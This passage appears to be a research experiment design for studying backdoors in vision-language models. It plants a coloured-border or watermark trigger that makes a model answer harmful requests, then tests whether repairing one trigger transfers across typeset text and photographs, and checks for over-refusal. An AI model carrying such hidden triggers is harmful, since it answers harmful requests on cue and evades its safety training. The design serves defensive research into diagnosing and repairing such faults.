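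1. Train two copies of a VLM on the same requests and pictures, with planted shortcuts that make it answer harmful requests. In the first copy, a coloured border triggers harmful answers to both typeset requests and photographs. In the second, the border triggers them for typeset requests and a watermark does so for photographs.
2. Add and remove the border and watermark to confirm that each one causes the intended failures.
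3. Repair the border shortcut in both copies, using the same typeset examples and no photographs.
4. Test both copies on harmful photographs that carry their own trigger, and on harmless photographs to check for over-refusal.

If the shared-cause explanation is right, the first copy should give fewer harmful answers to photographs, while the second should change little. If both copies improve equally, the improvement comes from something else, such as a general tendency to refuse.

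Planted shortcuts are simpler than most real faults, so engineers would also need to test the explanation on failures that arose naturally. They could diagnose several modes by intervention, then predict the sign of every cell in the transfer table before making any repair. These modes should include some that look alike but have different causes, and some that look different but share a cause. If transfer follows appearance more closely than cause, engineers can use the conditions in the failure reports to decide what to retest, without waiting for a diagnosis.
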